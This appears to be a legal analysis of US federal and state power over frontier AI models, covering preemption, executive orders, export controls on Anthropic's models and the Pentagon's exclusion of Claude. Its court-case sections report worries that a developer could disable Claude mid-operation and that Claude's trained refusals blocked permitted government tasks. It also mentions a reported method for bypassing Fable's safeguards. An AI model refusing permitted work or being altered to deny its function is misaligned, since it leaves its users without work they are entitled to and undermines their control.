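The state could answer that a dangerous model threatens its residents wherever the user is. A person in Nevada could use it to attack a California power grid, and blocking Californian users would not stop them. If the state had good evidence of this risk, the local benefit would be far greater than in *MITE*. California could also frame its order as a rule about local conduct, such as running unsafe servers in San Francisco. No court has decided how to weigh such a danger against the loss of a model that millions of people in other states use. Many judges would probably look for a narrower order first, as Schiltz did.

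Open release makes a narrower order difficult, because people can share posted weights across state lines. A ban on posting them would affect the whole country, while a ban limited to downloads in California would achieve little.

### What the December 2025 order can do

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal statute overrides state law if Congress says so, if the two conflict, or if federal rules leave no room for state ones. A federal agency's regulation can do the same if Congress gave the agency the necessary authority. An executive order that merely states the president's policy cannot override state law.

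President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs officials to act against state laws until Congress adopts one, but it does not cancel any state law. It also calls on Trump's advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on several subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI.

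Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reviewed the results in a commentary for WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation.

| Official or agency | Task under the order | Status on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | Overdue |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband funding | Overdue |
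| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | Waiting for Commerce's list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | Overdue |

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to include state laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Two Republican members of Congress asked the department to add the RAISE Act and Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Listing a law would not invalidate it.

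The communications commission would have to show that its authority over wire and radio communication extends to AI models, which is doubtful. The trade commission's task rests on a federal ban on deceptive business practices, under the theory that a state forces a developer to deceive customers by making it alter a truthful output. But a developer that adjusts a hiring tool and tells employers so has not obviously deceived anyone. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so a court need not accept it. The theory would not affect most of SB 53, which requires disclosures and leaves the content of a model's answers to its developer.

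Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the order as at odds with how the law has developed. *Pataki* was a 1997 ruling against a New York law on indecent online material, made when website operators could hardly tell where their readers were. *Ross* and better location technology have since weakened arguments like the one in *Pataki*.

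### The task force in court

In the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), the attorney general tells the new group to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. In November 2026, the department set up a separate task force to coordinate enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

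The Justice Department's main filing so far supported xAI in its suit against Colorado, whose law was the only one the order named. Jung counts the case as the task force's first victory, but according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department did not respond when Axios asked whether the filing was part of the work the order required. The victory was also only the agreed pause in enforcement. The department left the commerce clause claim to xAI, and the court may never rule on it because Colorado has repealed the law.

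In August 2026 the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department cited the December order in its filing and warned states against harming national and economic security. The department objected that Minnesota's ban would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while federal law would not. A state law can cover more than a federal one without conflicting with it, so this difference does not establish preemption.

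On 4 September the trial judge refused to block Minnesota's ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and xAI's claims rested only on the First Amendment. An appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither this case nor Colorado's has produced a ruling on whether state AI laws burden the national market too heavily.

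Jung expects the department to have more difficulty when it sues without a company like xAI. Even successful suits would remove state laws only one at a time. He concludes that broad preemption has to come from Congress.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress has clear power to set national rules for frontier models, because companies sell them across state lines. But it cannot directly forbid state legislatures from passing laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that a federal law validly preempts state law only if it regulates private parties or gives them rights. A bill that replaces state duties with federal ones meets this condition more easily than a bill that only bans state AI laws.

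Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate rejected it 99–1. Several proposals have followed:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would override state laws that conflict with it.
- A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary practices. Jung thinks this could eventually displace state law by implication, although voluntary advice seems a weak basis for that.
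- A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years.
- A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

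The preemption clause in the House draft would leave in place general laws and state rules on activities after deployment, including the "distribution, offering, or use" of an AI system. SB 53's safety framework requirement covers how a company develops its models, so the draft would probably preempt much of it. The transparency report is harder to classify because developers must publish it when they release a model. Anthropic has argued for reading federal preemption narrowly and resolving doubts in favor of the states.

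Preemption would not end the First Amendment dispute. The House draft would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A developer that objects to California's requirement to publish its opinion of those risks could raise the same objection to the federal requirement.

The draft met immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs a House AI commission, denounced all efforts to preempt state laws.

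By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general preemption law for AI. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new majorities could produce a federal standard but do not expect the midterm elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

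## What the president can order, and what needs Congress

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI models, so presidents and federal agencies have relied on older statutes to issue orders to developers. Congress wrote those statutes to address arms production, foreign threats and sensitive exports.

### A reporting duty and a voluntary review

President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to report how they protected their model weights from theft and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report any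 computing cluster in a single data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry toward military needs. One section lets the government demand information from companies, and Commerce had long used it to survey military suppliers. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the AI reports permanent. Every quarter, companies would have to disclose any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

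Conservative critics argued that this went beyond the act, which lets the government collect information only to carry out the act. They doubted that safety tests of a commercial chatbot had much to do with military supplies, and objected to turning an occasional survey into a standing duty. Commerce answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so it needed to know who could build them and whether they were reliable. That is a plausible reason to ask about computing power and security, but a less convincing one to ask about every risk a model might pose to consumers.

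No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), and Commerce never finished the rule.

Trump signed his own order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models." According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners," whom the company and the government select together. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing,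 preclearance, or permitting requirement."

Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic the letter that blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the restriction. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had influenced the release of three models within a month of Trump's voluntary order, whereas Biden's order was compulsory but gave the government no power to stop a model.

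### Why critics call it licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but believes that together the steps amount to one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the letter that eased the restrictions on Anthropic as the beginning of government control over releases. In that letter, Commerce noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government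 acted after release and without published thresholds.

The label "licensing" is partly accurate. Developers now show officials their models and wait for a favorable answer, much as they would under a license. But a licensing law makes release without permission illegal, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI would have broken a law by launching on its original date.

The White House finished its framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the rules. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether developers may share their models with other governments. Cloud Watch (2026), a Japanese technology site, reported in August that the review leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants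 the text released. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers mostly did not get the preview that large companies received.

The administration has since put more weight on pledges. At the end of September six developers signed a joint commitment to stronger internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding," and officials announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do the following by 31 December:

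- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

Pledges can have legal effects even if nobody can enforce them directly. A company that falsely tells customers it follows a safety commitment may face a deception claim. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm also expects more congressional oversight in 2027, which may make the framework's terms public.

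### What the president can do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, and Congress had rejected a proposal to grant a similar power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Courts now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. The table adds AI examples to Jackson's three categories.

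| What Congress has done | The president's position | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | Strongest | Stopping the export of a model's weights to a foreign army under export-control law |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | Ordering a developer to delay a release within the United States, with no statute to cite |
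| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | Weakest; the president must have a power that Congress cannot limit | Using an emergency statute to block material that the same statute exempts |

The president needs no statute to ask for cooperation, so the review in Executive Order 14409 is lawful as long as it is truly voluntary. When an administration gives orders instead, it will almost always claim that Congress authorized them, because presidential power is strongest with that authorization. Lawsuits over AI orders are therefore likely to depend on what particular statutes mean.

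### Broad orders and vague statutes

The major questions doctrine makes it harder to read a sweeping power into a vague statute. The Supreme Court has used it to reject a plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans under a power to ensure safe workplaces. The justices look at how much is at stake, whether earlier presidents claimed the same power, and whether that power fits the rest of the statute.

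The justices disagreed about the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" the importation of foreign property to deal with an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

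All six justices in the majority agreed that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the act lists nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit," and that none refers to raising revenue. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

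The ruling is of limited use to developers against an export ban. The act expressly lets a president "prohibit" exports, so a ban on sending a model abroad fits its words much better than a tariff did. The ruling would be more useful against a president who demanded a share of a developer's foreign sales in return for permission to export, because Roberts noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports altogether.

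The tariff ruling also leaves open how the major questions doctrine applies to national security. The government argued for an exception in foreign affairs, and the three dissenters agreed. Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, but he set aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs." A developer fighting an export order therefore cannot count on the doctrine. It would have a better chance against an agency that used an old statute to decide which models Americans may use at home, since that power would be new and enormously important to the economy. The Biden reporting rule would have been a poor target, because it only required a few companies to report information.

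### How much power Congress can hand over

Congress cannot give away its lawmaking power, even explicitly. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the officials who carry it out. This test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935.

The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) hoped to change that. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and Congress set no maximum. The Court upheld the system 6–3. Justice Kagan found that the statute gave the commission enough guidance because it describes who should benefit and which services should qualify, and requires that the funding be "sufficient." She read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The Court also allowed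 the commission to use a private company to estimate the charges, because the commission makes the final decision.

A law that let Commerce restrict models posing a severe risk of mass casualties would almost certainly give enough guidance to satisfy this ruling. Congress could probably also let private auditors test the models, as long as officials decided what to do with the results. A law that let the president restrict any model "as the president sees fit," with no further guidance, would invite a challenge, but the government could cite Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion, in which he said Congress has more freedom to delegate in national security and foreign affairs.

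### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining a model than to stopping one. Under its main power, the president can make companies fill defense contracts before other orders. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act to get unlimited use of Claude, according to Anthropic's complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. The government instead used procurement statutes to exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

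The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, but the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defense. An administration that tried to use this power to keep a dangerous model off the market would probably struggle to show scarcity, because officials who want to restrict a model usually fear that it will spread too easily. The act applies most naturally to AI safety through the reporting power that Biden used, which cannot halt a release.

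### Emergency economic powers

The emergency statute Trump used for his tariffs allows broader orders, but only if the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mostly from abroad. The order must also concern property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president could use the statute to stop a developer from serving a hostile government or a sanctioned company, but it is a weak basis for ordering the developer to stop serving Americans.

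Administrations have already applied the statute to cloud computing. In January 2024, Commerce proposed using it to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia also cover some cloud services.

Congress limited the statute in 1988 by exempting "informational materials," which include publications, films and artworks. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational, since people read them much as they read a website.

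The Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists. This could exclude a chatbot's answers, which are easy to recognize as information but do not exist until a user asks for them. Model weights already exist, but they are harder to recognize as information because people do not read them. A court could decide that the Treasury's interpretation is too narrow, because the statute does not require material to exist already. The exemption also does not cover some exports that the government already controls for security reasons, so it might not protect a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

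### Export controls and access to a running model

Commerce used a different statute for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology without a declared emergency, and it does not contain the exemption for informational materials.

The department's letter of 12 June required a license before any foreign person could access the models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

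Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights are the easiest to treat as technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when people use the model, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who can get at them.
- Some outputs might qualify, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon could meet that definition, while a recipe for soup could not.
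- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the rules, which have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Lutnick's letter targeted the models and all access to them. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on its "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answering a prompt probably does not release the model. A user never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

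The government's best reply is that a rival could acquire some of what makes a model valuable through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though, as the essay points out, people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Distillation is better evidence that Congress should update the law than that the current rule already covers every conversation with a model.

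In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. A developer could cite the bill as evidence that Commerce currently lacks this power. That evidence is modest, because one chamber cannot change the law and legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt.

The letter was also much broader than its stated reason. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian spy. Commerce had often sent similar letters about chip sales to China, but those usually named particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls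 work by targeting defined uses, not by taking a service offline for a whole class of people. Commerce could answer that a company can't block only the spies if it can't identify its users.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a way to bypass Fable's safeguards was a grave problem and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

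A court might never have resolved that dispute. The export-control act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge arbitrary agency action. A developer can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute, but it cannot ask a judge to overturn the order just because the evidence is weak. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

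While Anthropic negotiated, its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It claimed that the order went beyond what either the export-control act or the emergency statute allows, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for a judge to block.

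### Published weights and the 2025 rule

Export-control rules generally do not apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain and share freely. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exception might have helped Anthropic. The exception seems to fit Fable poorly, because Anthropic let the public use the model but never published its weights. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download has a much stronger claim to the exception.

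The short-lived rule on model weights followed the same distinction. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule requiring developers to get a license before sending most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the requirements would have stifled innovation.

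As a result, export law offers the least control over published weights, whose release is the hardest to undo. The Commerce Department wrote the exception for published material and could narrow it, as it once did for encryption. A developer would then bring a First Amendment challenge like the one in *Bernstein*.

### When a request becomes a threat

An administration can avoid all these statutory limits if developers agree to its requests, but the First Amendment still restricts how officials obtain that agreement. The main case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned pressure on insurance companies.

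Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others to stay away, but they may not threaten a company with punishment, or offer it leniency, to suppress someone's speech. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook some insurance violations if they stopped doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the NRA's free speech rights.

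Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The government's request about GPT-5.6 looks coercive on some of these points. Commerce had just shown that it could take a rival's models offline, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news." But nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI, and courts do not treat every request from a powerful agency as an implied threat.

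The criminal penalties applied to Anthropic's export order, not to the voluntary framework, though the law firm Spencer Fane argues that they made the framework coercive in practice. A developer could cite the penalties as evidence of what it feared, but would still have to connect that fear to something officials said or did in its own case.

It would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Officials who asked for a delay to fix a security flaw would argue that they cared only about what the model could do. Its claim would be much stronger if officials asked it to change a model's answers about the president before they approved the release. The Center for American Progress fears secret demands of this kind but does not report any.

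A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not sue, but a customer might try, as the NRA did in *Vullo* when the insurers did not. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes that difficult. In that case, social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts, and the Supreme Court held that the users could not sue, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A customer of OpenAI would have somewhat better evidence, since Altman wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on."

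Winning damages is even harder. In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim against Vullo herself because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Anyone who suspects coercion would do better to quickly ask a court for an order to stop it.

### What Congress could require

Congress could give most of these powers a firm legal basis. Its power over interstate commerce covers the frontier models that companies sell, and probably models that a company uses only internally or gives away. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because such use, taken together, could affect the national market.

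A federal statute could therefore require reports on large training runs, tests before release, outside audits, or a license for the most dangerous models. It could also let officials suspend a model in an emergency. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set real standards and a defined process for restricting models. Days before the June letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Clear statutory authority to do such things would answer the *Youngstown* and major questions objections.

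The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should also be able to override a decision to restrict a model. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision by itself, so an override would need a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to defeat a veto. A president is unlikely to sign a bill lifting a restriction that the administration has just imposed. A restriction that expired after 60 days unless Congress renewed it would avoid this problem.

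Even a clearly authorized order would have to comply with the Bill of Rights. The speech and trade-secret objections to state disclosure laws would apply to federal ones too, and a requirement to get a license before publishing weights might still need *Freedman*'s procedural safeguards. If officials wanted to inspect a developer's records without a warrant, the Fourth Amendment would usually require them to let the developer object before a neutral decision-maker first, as the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about hotel guest registers.

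Due process would govern emergency shutdowns. Companies are normally entitled to a hearing before the government closes part of their business, but the Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The law in that case let federal inspectors stop a coal mine at once if it threatened public safety, and the operator could then seek a prompt review. Congress could copy that arrangement for AI, but it would have to define the danger that justifies an immediate stop and give the developer a hearing within days.

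## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's Claude

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's model Claude from its systems without first giving the company a hearing. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. A trial judge in California ruled for the company, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon. The judges disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether they should have heard from the company before acting.

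### How a contract dispute became a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

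In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's term by 27 February. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act.
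- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic received notice the next day.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (An account of the D.C. Circuit's ruling dates this order to 6 March.)

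The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

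### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws. One is section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010. Anthropic challenged its use before Lin. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under that law, so Anthropic had to file a separate case there.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
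|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other orders under review | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban for contractors | None |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Not proved |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin blocked all of the government actions before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other exclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department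 of War*.

Neither ruling cancels the other. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

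### Why the California court set its designation aside

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and thought a supplier that openly insists on contract terms was not committing such an act.

The Pentagon answered that Anthropic's hostile public statements made sabotage more likely. Lin found no evidence for that conclusion. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

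The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Before using section 3252, the secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

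Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company's brief references to procurement statutes did not establish that he had.

### What "manipulate" means in the 2018 act

The 2018 act defines supply chain risk more broadly, to also include the possibility that someone will "manipulate" how a product is designed or runs and thereby "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that this definition requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a website about AI, quotes his explanation that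 the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, and each refusal may deny the military something it wanted. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the court's observation that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once. Lin describes one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

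Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had already installed. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever. This is true, but Lin had found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The remaining danger is that a new version contains a restriction that the tests miss.

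Rao raised a related concern at oral argument, calling Claude "a fundamental black box" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The concern is reasonable, because people could die if a model refused an order in combat. But it applies to every frontier developer, since all of them shape their models through training and none can fully explain what the models will do. It is therefore a stronger reason for the Pentagon to test models carefully than to exclude one company.

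Katsas also accepted Hegseth's decision not to look for a milder measure. He thought a "clean break" would spare the Pentagon the delay and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin, applying the older law, had wanted evidence that someone had considered alternatives.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. The act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," which describe hostile acts. Judges often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product.

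She also warned that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept whatever the secretary demanded or risk the same label. At oral argument she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others may not require malice. In 2018, it also wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary." But those words identify only who may pose a risk, so they do not settle what "manipulate" means.

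Henderson's reading fits the list better. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. The word would also cover ordinary software companies, since a program that stops working when a license expires is designed to deny its function. On the majority's view, such a company's main protection is the secretary's judgment that it poses no serious danger.

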